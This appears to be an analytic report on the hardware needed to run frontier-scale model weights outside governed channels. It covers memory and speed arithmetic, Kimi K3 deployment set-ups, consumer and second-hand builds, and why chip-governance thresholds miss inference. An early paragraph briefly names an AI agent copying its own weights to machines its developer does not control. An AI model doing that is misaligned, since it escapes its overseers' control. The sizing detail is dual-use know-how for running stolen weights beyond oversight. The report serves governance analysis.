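# Hardware needed to run and deploy frontier-scale AI model weights outside governed channels

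## What it takes to hold, run and govern model weights

A trained large language model is a very large file of numbers, called weights or parameters, that hold what the model learned. Anyone with the file and enough suitable hardware can run the model without the developer's help or knowledge. The key hardware is the accelerator, a chip built for AI calculations, such as Nvidia's H100. From here on, "chip" means an accelerator.

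Governed channels are those in which someone other than the user keeps a record of AI hardware or can refuse service: licensed chip sales, cloud providers that identify their customers, data centres whose owners report them, and the developers' own services. Weights leave these channels in three ways. A developer may publish them as an open-weight model that anyone can download. An intruder or an insider may steal them from the developer's servers. A model working as an agent, with access to a computer and the internet, may copy its own weights to a machine that its developer does not control. The new holder avoids the cost of training but still has to find chips to run the model.

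### The gap between training and running

Training means feeding a model text and adjusting its weights. Running the model, called inference, doesn't change the weights. Models read and write in tokens, each roughly three quarters of an English word. For every token, each weight in use takes part in one multiplication and one addition, so a model with N weights needs about 2N operations per token. Training takes about 6N operations per token, because the computer must also work backwards through the model to find how each weight should change. Training on D tokens of text therefore takes about 6ND operations.

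Meta trained Llama 3 70B, a 70-billion-parameter model, on 15 trillion tokens and then published it. Patel and Singh (2026), in *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models*, use the 6ND rule to estimate that training took 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations. One H100 at its peak 16-bit speed, about 990 trillion operations a second, would need 200 years to do that. The finished weights take up 140 GB, which fits on two H100s with 80 GB of memory each. Those two chips would have to process 45 trillion tokens, three times the length of the training text, before running the model had used as much computation as training it.

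The gap between training and inference is wider at the frontier. As of mid-2026, the largest training run known to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI computing, was that of xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10²⁶ operations. At peak speed, that would take one H100 16,000 years, or 64,000 of them three months, and no chip sustains its peak speed for that long. Ord (2025) points out in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* that training benefits from having all the chips in one data centre, whereas operators can distribute inference over many sites. Two people can use the same model on machines that have no connection to each other.

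### Fitting the weights into memory

The weights normally sit in high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the fast memory packaged with a chip, for as long as the model runs. The amount a model needs is a short sum:

$$M = N \times \frac{\text{bits per weight}}{8} + M_{\text{KV}} + M_{\text{work}}$$

The first term is the weights in bytes. The second is the KV cache, which holds the text of the sessions in progress in processed form, and the third is working space for intermediate results. For a frontier-scale model the first term usually settles how many chips are necessary. With one trillion weights and H100s of 80 GB, which Nvidia sells in servers of eight, it works out like this:

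| Bits per weight | Size of the weights | Fewest 80 GB chips, weights alone | Eight-chip servers | Memory left over in those servers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 2 TB | 25 | 4 | 560 GB |
| 8 | 1 TB | 13 | 2 | 280 GB |
| 4 | 0.5 TB | 7 | 1 | 140 GB |

The weights completely fill the 25 chips in the first row, leaving no memory for even one session, so the server count is the more practical figure. Newer chips reduce all these numbers. Nvidia's B200 has 192 GB of memory, so 11, 6 or 3 of them hold the same weights.

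Quantisation stores each weight with fewer bits, and the table shows how much hardware this saves. Patel and Singh describe a method, GPTQ, that reduces weights to three or four bits with minimal loss of accuracy and can process a 175-billion-parameter model in a few chip-hours. Weights probably can't be compressed much further. Zhao and Liu (2026), in *Heterogeneous Computing*, think that better number formats might at best allow 2 bits, which would halve the figures in the bottom row again.

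A mixture-of-experts design reduces the arithmetic needed for each token but not the memory needed to hold the model. Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, has a trillion weights, most of them in separate blocks called experts. Each token passes through only a few experts and so uses about 32 billion weights. The next token may need different experts, so all of them must stay loaded. At 4 bits per weight, Kimi K2.6 therefore takes up 500 GB, like any other model with a trillion weights. Its successor, Kimi K3, has 2.8 trillion weights and takes up proportionately more.

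The KV cache depends on use. It spares the model from reprocessing the whole conversation for each new token, and *Language Models Can Control Their Own Attention* (2026) has a good picture for it, a private notebook for each session that gains one entry per token. For a standard design its size per session is

$$M_{\text{KV}} = 2 \times \text{layers} \times \text{key-value heads} \times \text{head size} \times \text{tokens} \times \text{bytes per number}$$

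where the 2 is there because the model stores two sets of numbers, keys and values. Llama 3 70B has 80 layers, 8 key-value heads and a head size of 128. At two bytes per number it adds a third of a megabyte per token, which makes 1.3 GB for a text of 4,000 tokens and 43 GB for one of 128,000. Newer designs compress the cache. In the calculations of Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026), Kimi K2.6 needs only 280 MB for 8,000 tokens, or 35 kilobytes per token, partly because the researchers assume one byte per number.

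On that basis, the spare 140 GB on the single server in the table's last row has room for about 500 sessions of 8,000 tokens each, or about 30 sessions of 128,000, before any allowance for working space. Agent sessions tend to be long. Zhao and Liu report that a coding agent's text can quickly reach 300,000 tokens and sometimes passes a million, since every file it opens and every test it runs adds more. They calculate that, for a 70-billion-parameter model without experts, most agent workloads need more memory per request than one B200 has.

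Working space is the hardest term to estimate because it depends on the software. Chen (2026), in *Memory-Bound but Not Bandwidth-Limited*, ran a 7-billion-parameter model with an 8,192-token text on a 24 GB chip. Weights and cache took up 15.7 GB, but peak memory use was 23.2 GB. Chen used test code rather than a tuned serving system, and the model was small, so the proportion does not carry over to a trillion parameters. Still, a plan that leaves no memory beyond what weights and cache need is likely to fail.

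### Reading the prompt, writing the answer

A model runs in two stages that place very different demands on hardware. In the first, prefill, it reads the whole prompt in parallel and builds the KV cache. The chip uses each weight it fetches from memory for thousands of tokens at once, so its arithmetic speed limits how fast prefill runs. In the second, decoding, the model writes the answer one token at a time, and the chip must fetch the active weights from memory again for each token. Each token requires little arithmetic, so most of the chip's computing capacity sits idle while the chip waits for data.

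For one session, then, memory bandwidth puts a ceiling on writing speed:

$$\text{tokens per second} \leq \frac{\text{memory bandwidth}}{\text{active weights} \times \text{bytes per weight}}$$

Eight H100s read 26.8 TB a second between them. A trillion-parameter model that uses all its weights for every token, at 4 bits, would have to move 500 GB per token and could write at most 54 tokens a second. A mixture-of-experts model of the same size with 32 billion active weights moves 16 GB and has a ceiling of nearly 1,700. (Long texts lower both figures, because the chip must reread the KV cache as well.)

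Nobody gets the formula's 1,700 tokens a second from such a server this way. Chen timed small models serving one session on four kinds of Nvidia chip. With a short text, one 7-billion-parameter model ran at 81% of the theoretical ceiling on the L4, which has slow memory, but at only 27% on the H100. Part of the loss on the H100 came from the delay in launching the many small operations that make up each step. This delay has little effect when memory is slow. Removing most of it made the H100 about 26% faster, which leaves much of the loss unexplained.

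Several chips sharing one model lose time in another way. They have to combine partial results a few times in every layer, and the exchange takes longer as the group grows. Erdil (2025), in *Inference economics of language models*, adds this delay to the formula:

$$\text{time per token} = t_{\text{network}} + \max\left(\frac{pN}{nB},\ \frac{2Nb}{nC}\right)$$

Here p is bytes per weight, n is the number of chips, B and C are each chip's bandwidth and calculating speed, and b is the number of sessions in progress. The first term in the brackets is the time to read the weights, and the second is the time for the arithmetic. Adding chips shrinks both terms but lengthens the network delay, so a single session runs fastest at a certain number of chips. In Erdil's simplest version of the model, Llama 3 70B reaches its top speed of 234 tokens a second on 26 H100s.

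Epoch AI fitted a similar model to 111 measured runs of Kimi K2.5, which has the same architecture as K2.6. The fit implied that the systems used 30% of their rated memory bandwidth, with a fixed delay of 5 milliseconds per token. Applying those losses to the example of eight H100s reduces the ceiling of 1,700 tokens a second to roughly 140. This estimate is rough because the measurements cover several kinds of system, but it is a far better guide to the speed one user would see.

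### Batching

Serving one person at a time would waste nearly all of a server's calculating power. Operators therefore process many sessions together, which is called batching, so that each reading of the weights serves all of them. Erdil's formula puts the natural limit of batching at the point where the arithmetic takes as long as reading the weights. This limit doesn't depend on the size of the model, which cancels out when the two times are set equal.

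$$b^* = \frac{pC}{2B}$$

For an H100 with 16-bit weights, b\* is about 300 sessions. In the ideal case of short texts and a model without mixture-of-experts layers, the same chips can run that many sessions at once without slowing any of them down, producing about 300 times the total output of a single session.

Batching helps somewhat less when a model is divided into experts. If one session needs a thirty-second of the experts for its next token, a second session probably needs different ones. With random routing, a hundred sessions together use about 96% of the experts, so the chips read nearly all 500 GB of weights at every step. The first hundred or so sessions therefore slow one another down. Later sessions use experts that are already being read, so they add little beyond their own KV caches, which can't be shared across a batch.

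Epoch AI estimated how output changes with the number of users for Kimi K2.6 on a rack of 72 Nvidia GB200 chips, with prompts of 8,000 tokens and answers of 1,000. Reading the weights takes 0.87 milliseconds per step. While memory is the bottleneck, idle arithmetic units can process the next prompts, so total output grows until the rack serves about 870 users at once. Beyond that, arithmetic is the bottleneck and adding users only slows the answers. With prompts of 25,000 tokens, output stops growing at 130 users. Epoch AI expects the rack to produce 400,000 tokens a second with the shorter prompts, after correcting for measured losses and using a small draft model to propose tokens for the large one to check. A single session on the same hardware would get hundreds of tokens a second.

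### Two meanings of "copy"

That rack holds one set of weights and serves 870 people, so it could be described as running one copy of the model or 870. Writers on AI use "copy" in both senses, often without saying which they mean. Below, an instance is one complete set of weights loaded on hardware and ready to run, and a session is one agent or conversation in progress.

Large numbers of copies are nearly always counts of sessions, and none of the following forecasts requires a million separate sets of weights. *Counting AGIs* quotes the researcher Tom Davidson as saying that the chips used to train GPT-4 could run about 300,000 copies of it in parallel, each producing 10 words a second. Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei has spoken of "millions" of copies of a future model, a figure that Ord discusses. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* projects that a leading company will run about a million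 copies on 6% of its computing power, at 500 words a second each.

The number of chips needed to run 300,000 copies of Kimi K2.6 on GB200 racks depends on whether a "copy" means a session or an instance of the model. If it means a session with an 8,000-token prompt, 345 racks, or about 25,000 chips, are enough. If it means an instance with its own rack, 21.6 million chips are needed. Packing the instances as tightly as memory allows, at three chips each, reduces that to 900,000. Confusing the two meanings can therefore make an estimate 36 to 870 times too high or too low. A reader might dismiss a smuggled server because it "runs one copy", even though it can serve many sessions, or think a fleet of agents is impossible because they assume each agent needs its own hardware.

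The number of sessions also does not determine how much work gets done. Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* describes one method that gives around 100,000 workers by comparing the available computing power with what a human brain might use, but its own estimate is about 500 times higher. A session count is meaningful only when the speed, length of text and model are also specified.

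### H100-equivalents

Fleets contain many kinds of chip, so analysts add them up in H100-equivalents. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, the conversion divides a chip's peak 8-bit operations per second by the H100's and multiplies the result by the number of chips. Google's seventh-generation TPU is about 2.3 times as fast as an H100, so a million of them count as about 2.3 million H100-equivalents.

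Epoch AI calls the H100-equivalent an imperfect proxy, and its flaw is serious for inference because it ignores memory. Nvidia's H200 calculates at the same speed as the H100, so it counts as one H100-equivalent. But it has 141 GB of memory to the H100's 80 GB and reads it 43% faster. Holding a trillion weights at 4 bits takes four H200s or seven H100s. A rule that counts only calculating speed would therefore rate four H100s the same as four H200s, even though the four H100s couldn't load the model.

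The mismatch also shows in the global totals. In November 2026, Epoch AI's *AI chips* listed a new index that takes into account memory and the links between chips. By that index, the world's capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its computing power, measured in 8-bit operations, grew 2.6-fold. H100-equivalents are still the usual unit and work well enough for training, but questions about running a model also require a figure for memory.

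### What chip governance tries to do

Weights are hard to control because they are easy to copy, whereas chips are physical objects that few companies can make. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) use this contrast to argue for governing AI through its hardware in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*. Authorities can detect large concentrations of chips, deny chips to particular buyers and measure how much computing power they provide. The aims are to see who is developing and using advanced AI, to influence who gets the means to do so, and to enforce prohibitions.

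Sastry and colleagues' argument about detection depends on size, since they have in mind thousands of chips in a large data centre that draws a lot of power. As one of their privacy safeguards, they recommend excluding small-scale computing from governance. That exclusion makes sense for training, because a frontier training run cannot be small, but an instance of the resulting model can run on a single eight-chip server, far below the scale they considered.

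The legal thresholds are also based on training compute. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, and a since-revoked US order required reports above 10²⁶. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) compares these and the emerging British rules and finds that none of their thresholds imposes an obligation on inference. Ord notes a partial exception in a European code of practice, which requires developers to consider inference compute when they assess a model's risks, but that duty also falls on the developer. Someone who downloads or steals finished weights and runs them does no training, and so stays below the training thresholds however powerful the model is.

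Ord worries that heavy use of inference could make a model trained below the training compute threshold as capable as one trained above it. Ruiloba Portilla (2026), in *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, checked this against benchmark data and found less cause for concern. Models with more training scored higher at every inference budget, and the gains from extra inference levelled off. On a test of hard science questions, models trained with a tenth of the compute needed 1.6 million tokens to match what the larger ones did with 111,000. That is about 14 times as many, though Ruiloba Portilla's summary gives the ratio as 1.4 orders of magnitude, or about 25. Training compute therefore remains a fair guide to which models are worth worrying about, but it doesn't show who is running them.

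Ord concludes that heavier inference also makes model weights less attractive to steal. If a model needs a hundred times more computing per task to do its best work, a thief who wants to run it at scale still has to pay nearly the full cost. The exception is a thief with only a few tasks in mind, such as getting information about chemical or biological weapons, who can afford to spend heavily on each one. That spending makes more models good enough for the purpose. The hardware needed for a dangerous use therefore depends at least as much on the number of tasks as on the size of the model.

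Most existing tools for governing inference work inside the governed channels. Cloud providers can check who their customers are, but Ansari points out that the usual checks suit large customers who commit to long jobs, whereas inference arrives as many small requests, many of them generated by programs. Monitoring built into the chips is less developed. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), most mechanisms of that kind are for training; software can currently tell training workloads from inference workloads, but this may soon change as the two become more alike. Ansari rates twenty mechanisms for inference and finds that fifteen already have a technical basis in commercial use. The ratings rest on evidence from four large vendors, assume a cooperative operator, and don't cover hardware that people run for themselves. Ansari finds none of the twenty adequate against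 a capable state running the model for itself.

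## Serving one copy of Kimi K3, a 2.8-trillion-parameter model

Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3 on 27 July 2026. It reported that only two of the models it compared with K3 performed better overall, the closed models Claude Fable 5 from Anthropic and GPT-5.6 Sol from OpenAI. Within weeks, chip makers, software teams and hosting companies had described the machines they ran K3 on, making it the best-documented case of the hardware needed to run one copy of a frontier-scale model.

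### What the 1.56 terabytes contain

Moonshot AI's model card, *Kimi K3*, lists 2.8 trillion parameters, with 104 billion active for each token. Each mixture-of-experts layer has 896 experts and routes each token through 16 of them. *Deconstructing the Kimi K3 Report* (2026) repeats more exact figures from the technical report, 2.78 trillion and 104.2 billion. Some secondary pages give a much lower active count, such as the 50 billion estimated in *Kimi K3 reveals how a giant frontier AI model works*, which was written before the weights came out.

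The published files, together called the checkpoint, take up 1.56 TB. At exactly 4 bits per weight they would take up 1.39 TB. The model's configuration file explains the gap, according to SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K3*, a reference page from a firm that studies the chip industry. Moonshot stored only the selectable experts in a 4-bit format, MXFP4, and left the attention layers and the parts that every token uses unquantised, at 16 bits. MXFP4 also needs an 8-bit scaling factor for every 32 weights, so its real cost is 4.25 bits per weight. AMD (2026) went through all 497,220 blocks of numbers in the checkpoint and counted 1,446 GB of selectable experts and 114 GB of everything else. Working backwards from those sizes gives Moonshot's total:

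$$\frac{1{,}446 \times 8}{4.25} + \frac{114 \times 8}{16} \approx 2{,}722 + 57 = 2{,}779 \text{ billion parameters}$$

The 16 of 896 experts active for each token hold 49 billion parameters. Adding the 57 billion outside the experts and subtracting about 2 billion for the image encoder and vocabulary table gives 104 billion active parameters. The lower estimate of 50 billion comes from taking 16/896 of the whole model, which ignores the parameters that every token uses regardless of its experts.

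This mistake doesn't change the memory needed, but it makes the calculated speed limit about five times too high. The calculation assumes the chips read 25 GB per token, which is the size of fifty billion parameters at 4 bits, when they must actually read 26 GB of experts and 111 GB of 16-bit weights, or 137 GB in all.

### The smallest installations

| Chip | Memory per chip | Fewest chips for the weights | Documented set-up | Memory left per chip | Rated power | Rent per hour |
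|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 80 GB | 20 | 32 (4 servers) | 20 GB | 41 kW | – |
| H200 | 141 GB | 12 | 16 (2 servers) | 33 GB | 20 kW | – |
| B200 | 192 GB | 9 | 16 (2 servers) | 84 GB | 29 kW | $26–34 |
| B300 | 288 GB | 6 | 8 (1 server) | 83 GB | 14 kW | $18–24 |
| AMD MI355X | 288 GB | 6 | 8 (1 server) | 83 GB | 15 kW | about $12 |

The set-ups come from *Kimi K3*, a deployment guide for SGLang, one of the two main open-source programs for serving large models. Chips that share a model each keep their own copy of some parts, about 11 GB per chip by AMD's placement rules, so less memory is left over than the checkpoint's size alone would suggest. Three H100 servers have 1,920 GB in total, comfortably more than the checkpoint, but with the duplicated parts each chip would have only about 4 GB free for sessions and working space, so H100 users need a fourth server.

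The B200 misses by very little. Eight of them hold 1,536 GB, 25 GB less than the checkpoint, and that shortfall of under 2% doubles the hardware. Storing the experts at 3 bits instead of 4 would bring the file down to about 1.2 TB and onto one B200 server, but Moonshot trained K3 to work at 4 bits, so a holder who went lower would have to accept some loss of quality. (Ordinary server memory can also hold part of a model, at a much lower speed.)

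*Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026), from vLLM, the other main serving program, says the model can "barely fit" on a B300 server. But AMD calculates that its MI355X, which has the same nominal memory, would still have about 83 binary gigabytes (slightly larger than ordinary gigabytes) free per chip with a million-token session loaded, before setting aside working space. AMD's test limited texts to 16,000 tokens.

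Operators often use more than the minimum hardware. SGLang doubles its H200 set-up to four servers for high total output, and vLLM notes that most commercial services spread the model over several servers. NVIDIA's *Kimi K3* deployment page has recipes for the GB200 and GB300, which pair B200s and B300s with Nvidia's own processors and are usually sold in racks of 72. The model fits on older chips, but *AgentX* (Quilici, Shan and Ibarra, 2026), a benchmark of coding-agent work, found that H100-generation chips run it poorly, partly because little effort had gone into tuning the software for them. SGLang has measured speed on the final weights for only two of its set-ups, both on a single B300 server, and has not rechecked accuracy for any set-up. It also lists a set-up with 32 of Huawei's Ascend A3 cards, so K3 doesn't depend on American chips.

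The rents are approximate. SemiAnalysis' *Running Kimi K3 on B300* prices a B300 at $2.26 to $3.00 an hour depending on the type of cloud provider, or $160,000 to $210,000 a year for a server running continuously. The B200 range is based on a remark by Umans, a small hosting company, that a B300 rents for about 1.4 times as much as a B200. The AMD figure is calculated from SemiAnalysis' *Running Kimi K3 on MI355X*, which gives 1,622 tokens a second per chip at $0.26 per million tokens at the cheapest tier, or about $1.50 an hour per chip. The power figures are maximum ratings for whole servers, except the MI355X figure, which is an estimate based on 1.4 kW per chip.

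### Room for sessions

K3 needs unusually little memory for long texts. Only 24 of its 93 layers keep a KV cache that grows with every token. The other 69 each keep a summary of fixed size. Together, these summaries take up about 54 MB per chip for each session on an eight-chip server. AMD puts the growing cache at 14.5 GB for a million tokens. That is 14 kilobytes per token, less than half of what Kimi K2.6 needs.

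The way the software divides the work can cancel this saving. Serving programs usually split attention between chips by head, but K3's compressed cache can't be split that way, so every chip stores all of it. LMSYS's *SGLang and Miles Add Day-0 Support for Kimi K3* (2026) describes a layout that instead gives each of eight chips every eighth token. On eight GB300s, this raised capacity from 1.5 million tokens to 12.2 million. When the SGLang team replayed real coding-agent sessions, output fell sharply at 16 sessions with the usual layout but was still rising at 48 with the new one.

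Umans' *Kimi K3 from day zero* shows that the number of sessions the same chips can serve depends heavily on the software setup. The company had no advance briefing from Moonshot, yet it was serving K3 on 16 B200s on the day the weights appeared. Its first layout, in vLLM, could safely handle two agent sessions at a time. With four or eight, the cache filled to between 95% and 98% and the sessions stopped making progress. A different layout in SGLang gave the same 16 chips room for 22.7 million tokens, or roughly 150 sessions of 150,000 tokens each. Umans did not test that load, and the figure counts only what fits in memory, so the true difference is smaller than 75-fold. An estimate of sessions based on chip count alone could still be wrong by a factor of ten or more.

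### Speed for one user

For one user without any shortcuts, vLLM measured 111 tokens a second on eight GB300s and 118 on sixteen. Doubling the hardware increased speed by only 6%, much as Erdil's formula would suggest.

Eight chips could in principle produce nearly 300 tokens a second, because with AMD's layout each chip reads about 27 GB per token, which takes 3.4 milliseconds at 8 TB a second. Actual speeds are lower mainly because of the time spent starting hundreds of small operations and waiting for chips to synchronise. LMSYS reports that the SGLang team's first working version produced 44 tokens a second for one user, and that fifteen rounds of software changes raised this to 112.5.

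Speculative decoding increases speed much more. A small draft model proposes several tokens, and K3 checks them all in one pass and keeps those it would have generated itself, so answer quality does not drop. In vLLM's test, this raised the speed from 118 to 370 tokens a second on sixteen chips and from 111 to 331 on eight. LMSYS reports about 423 tokens a second with its own draft model.

The speedup a user would see depends on how predictable the text is. vLLM's published commands run the speculative decoding test on the predictable part of its benchmark. K3 accepts about 4.7 tokens per step on that part and in coding, compared with 2.6 in creative writing. If each step takes equally long, 370 tokens a second for code becomes about 200 for fiction. *Kimi K3 DGX B300 inference benchmark*, by the Turkish AI company OpenZeka, reports a smaller gain on a single B300 server, from 101 to 188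 tokens a second.

With many users, speculation can slow output because the chips no longer have idle capacity for checking guesses that K3 then rejects. At 64 users, OpenZeka's server gave each user 27 tokens a second without speculation and 11 with it. Umans saw a slowdown with only eight agent sessions on its B200s, where total output fell from 174 to 127 tokens a second. In that test, K3 checked eight positions per step and kept 1.2 tokens on average. The software for dropping unpromising guesses early did not yet work with the layout Umans was using, and the company expects its result to change when it does.

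### Why Moonshot recommends 64 chips

In its release post, Moonshot AI recommends running K3 on "supernodes" of 64 or more accelerators, at least eight times the minimum. A supernode joins many chips with links about as fast as those inside a single server. Moonshot says inference is more efficient when more chips can exchange data at that speed. It gives no numbers, but most of the effect comes from how a mixture-of-experts model uses its memory.

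Each token uses one in every 56 experts. With 64 sessions on an eight-chip server, each expert receives about one token per step on average, so the chips do very little computation with the expert weights they read from memory. If the choice of experts is random, the 64 sessions together use about 68% of all experts at each step. Each chip then reads 124 GB of expert weights in about 15 milliseconds and 24 GB of common weights in another 3 milliseconds. This limits each user to at most about 54 tokens a second, twice the speed OpenZeka measured.

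Suppose 64 chips share one set of experts and serve 512 sessions, still eight per chip. Each chip holds 14 experts per layer instead of the equivalent of 112. At each step, it reads 23 GB of expert weights in under 3 milliseconds, and each expert now processes about nine tokens. Ignoring network delays, the limit rises to roughly 170 tokens a second for each user. An operator can use this gain to provide faster answers or add sessions until the answers slow down again.

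The larger installation also wastes less memory. Eight separate B300 servers would each hold a complete set of weights, and together these would take up 13.1 TB of the servers' 18.4 TB, including duplicated parts. If the 64 chips share one set of experts and each group of eight keeps its own copy of everything else, the weights take up 3 TB. That leaves 15.4 TB for sessions instead of 5.3 TB, almost three times as much on the same number of chips.

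Spreading the experts across many chips creates a lot of network traffic. In each of 92 layers, every token's intermediate result must be sent to the chips that hold its 16 experts, and the outputs must be sent back. Over an ordinary network, this can take longer than the calculation, so the vLLM project warns that spreading experts widely can slow responses for each user. Google Cloud therefore recommends the 72-chip racks for K3 and offers B200 servers with fast network cards as the alternative.

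Nobody has published a controlled comparison of 8 and 64 chips running K3 on the same work, so the throughput lost by using the smallest installation can only be estimated. Umans got 907 output tokens a second from one eight-chip B300 server, with 8,192 tokens of prompt for every 1,000 of answer. Counting prompt tokens as well, as LMSYS and SGLang do, that is about 1,040 tokens a second per chip. LMSYS reports 2,633 per chip for 32 GB300s, with half the chips reading prompts and half writing answers. SGLang reports about 3,000 per chip in a 64-chip test. On these figures, a single server would lose around 60% of the throughput its chips could achieve in a larger group. The real loss may well be smaller, because the tests used different prompts and software versions, and Umans emptied its cache before every round.

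More memory per chip can be worth more than a larger group of chips. SemiAnalysis' *Running Kimi K3 on GB200 NVL72* reports 6,083 tokens a second per chip on B300s, but only 4,579 on the GB200 rack, both at 50 tokens a second per user. (These totals are high because agents resend long texts that the server has mostly processed already.) The GB200 has a third less memory per chip than the B300. These results don't test Moonshot's advice, because the GB200 configurations for that benchmark in vLLM's *Kimi K3* recipe spread the model over 16 or 32 chips, not a whole rack.

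Umans reached a similar conclusion from its own bills. With 16 users, a B300 chip produced 69 output tokens a second and a B200 produced 23, so the B300 gave three times the output for 1.4 times the rent. The company moved to two B300 servers, one for reading prompts and one for writing answers. Output per chip rose only slightly, to 73 tokens a second, but the pair could serve 64 users at 32 tokens a second or better, compared with 16 users on one server.

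This kind of efficiency matters to companies that sell tokens by the million, but someone who holds the weights and has a limited number of tasks can ignore it. At 27 tokens a second for each of 64 users, OpenZeka's single server would generate about 150 million tokens a day, or over 100 million words.

### K3.1 Pro and closed models

Moonshot followed K3 with K3.1 Pro in autumn 2026. Two earlier releases in the series, K2.5 and K2.6, shared an architecture. If K3.1 Pro likewise keeps K3's size and number format, it needs the same hardware. A checkpoint a quarter larger than K3's would still fit on one B300 server with a tenth of the memory free. On four H100 servers, the extra size would use up most of the memory left for sessions.

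Developers of closed models don't publish the models' sizes. Quilici and colleagues place K3 in the same range as Anthropic's Mythos and Fable 5 and use it as a stand-in for them. They cite no source for this, so it is best read as an informed guess by analysts who work closely with the industry. "The same range" could cover a model half or twice as large, and the number format would matter as much as the size, so the next table covers a wide span. Each entry gives the fewest chips that can hold the weights, followed in brackets by the number of eight-chip servers needed to keep at least a tenth of the memory free.

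| Parameters | Bits per weight | Size of the weights | H100 | H200 | B200 | B300 or MI355X |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 trillion | 4 | 0.5 TB | 7 (1) | 4 (1) | 3 (1) | 2 (1) |
| 1 trillion | 8 | 1 TB | 13 (2) | 8 (1) | 6 (1) | 4 (1) |
| 3 trillion | 4 | 1.5 TB | 19 (3) | 11 (2) | 8 (2) | 6 (1) |
| 3 trillion | 8 | 3 TB | 38 (6) | 22 (3) | 16 (3) | 11 (2) |
| 10 trillion | 4 | 5 TB | 63 (9) | 36 (5) | 27 (4) | 18 (3) |
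| 10 trillion | 8 | 10 TB | 125 (18) | 71 (10) | 53 (8) | 35 (5) |

The table's figures are minimums. K3's checkpoint is 12% larger than its parameter count at 4 bits would suggest, and it needs four H100 servers rather than the three the table implies. Even so, increases in chip memory have offset much of the growth in model size. At 4 bits, ten trillion parameters fit on 18 B300s, while three trillion need 19 H100s. At 8 bits, ten trillion parameters take up about half the memory of one 72-chip GB300 rack.

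A stolen closed model would also need software that can run it. K3 worked on its first day because Moonshot had shared the architecture with the vLLM and SGLang teams in advance. Several parts of the model broke assumptions built into those teams' programs. A thief without the developer's serving code would have to write the equivalent. The SGLang team's first version ran at 44 tokens a second, about 40% of the speed it later reached without a draft model, so even an untuned version could be usable on the same chips.

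## Running a trillion-parameter model on consumer and second-hand hardware

In May 2026 a Reddit user called APFrisco ran Kimi K2.5, a trillion-parameter open-weight model from Moonshot, on a home-built workstation. The workstation's only accelerator was an Nvidia RTX 3060, a gaming card with 12 GB of memory, which is about a fortieth of what the weights need at 4 bits. The model generated roughly four tokens a second.

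Most of the weights sat in 768 GB of Intel Optane, according to Tom's Hardware's *768GB of cheap Intel Optane DIMM memory sticks*. Optane is a discontinued memory module, slower than ordinary memory but much faster than a solid-state drive. APFrisco bought six modules second-hand for much less than the price of the same amount of ordinary memory. The machine also had an Intel server processor, 192 GB of ordinary memory as a cache for the Optane, and an 850-watt power supply. It would count for very little under a rule that measures hardware in H100-equivalents.

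### Why slow memory is enough

In Kimi K2.5, each token passes through 8 of the 385 experts in a layer, according to SemiAnalysis' *B200 NVFP4 vs H200 INT4 on Kimi K2.5/K2.6*. Nearly all the weights are in the experts, so the chosen experts account for about 21 billion of the 32 billion weights that the model uses per token, and the parts that every token uses make up the other 11 billion. APFrisco put those common parts on the gaming card, where they take up 5.5 GB at 4 bits. The experts stayed in the Optane, and the server processor did their arithmetic. The slow memory therefore had to supply, for each token,

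$$\frac{8}{385} \times 1{,}000 \text{ billion weights} \times 0.5 \text{ bytes} \approx 10.4 \text{ GB}$$

Generating four tokens a second requires reading about 42 GB of weights a second. Six sticks of the machine's ordinary memory can deliver at most 128 GB a second, and Tom's Hardware describes Optane as two or three times slower than ordinary memory. The four tokens a second is the builder's own measurement, but it is about what such hardware should give. For a trillion-parameter model without experts, the same machine would have to read 500 GB per token, which would take 12 seconds.

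Optane is no longer made, so few people could copy this machine. Ordinary memory would be faster but more expensive. Solid-state drives are cheaper than either, and several hobbyists have stored a model's experts on one and loaded only those needed for the next token. Willison (2026) collected early results from March, in which Kimi K2.5 ran on a laptop with 128 GB of memory at about 1.7 tokens a second and a 397-billion-parameter model ran on an iPhone at 0.6 tokens a second.

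Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion parameters, is close to the limit of this method. In a post on Moonshot AI's page for the model, the developers of a program called WASTE describe running K3 on a laptop with 64 GB of memory. They first compressed the experts to 3 bits, which reduced the files to about 1.05 TB. Each token needs about 17 GB of expert weights, and the laptop's internal drive reads 12.8 GB a second. Including computation, each token takes three seconds. With an external USB drive, which reads less than a tenth as fast, each token takes 13 seconds.

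### Desktop computers with large memories

Some desktop computers now have enough memory to run the model without reading weights from the drive. Their graphics processor shares one large pool of memory with the main processor, so it can work on far more weights than a gaming card holds. AMD's *How to Run a One Trillion-Parameter LLM Locally* (2026) describes four such desktops with 128 GB each, connected by ordinary network cable at 5 gigabits a second. They ran a 375 GB version of Kimi K2.5 at 9.5 tokens a second, falling to 8.3 once the text reached 8,192 tokens.

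Apple's Mac Studio comes with up to 512 GB of memory. In a user-submitted benchmark on oMLX's page *Kimi-K2.6DQ3_K_M-q8*, a single Mac Studio with the M3 Ultra chip ran a compressed Kimi K2.6 at 22 tokens a second. Geerling (2025) tested a cluster of four Mac Studios in *1.5 TB of VRAM on Mac Studio*. Apple lent him the machines, which were worth just under $40,000 together. The 512 GB machines cost $11,699 each, and each Mac drew less than 250 watts. The cluster could hold a version of Kimi K2 Thinking, an earlier trillion-parameter model, that took up more than 600 GB. AppleInsider reports that the model ran at 21.6 tokens a second on two Macs and 28.3 on four. The link between the machines was new, and Geerling often had to restart the whole cluster. Apple (2026) announced a faster successor in August, also with up to 512 GB, and advertised it for running AI models locally.

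| Hardware | Model | Tokens written per second | Tokens per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laptop, 64 GB, experts on internal drive | Kimi K3 | 0.33 | 29,000 |
| Laptop, 128 GB, experts on internal drive | Kimi K2.5 | 1.7 | 147,000 |
| RTX 3060 and 768 GB of Optane | Kimi K2.5 | 4 | 346,000 |
| Four AMD desktops, 128 GB each | Kimi K2.5 | 8.3–9.5 | 720,000–820,000 |
| One Mac Studio, 512 GB | Kimi K2.6 | 22 | 1.9 million |
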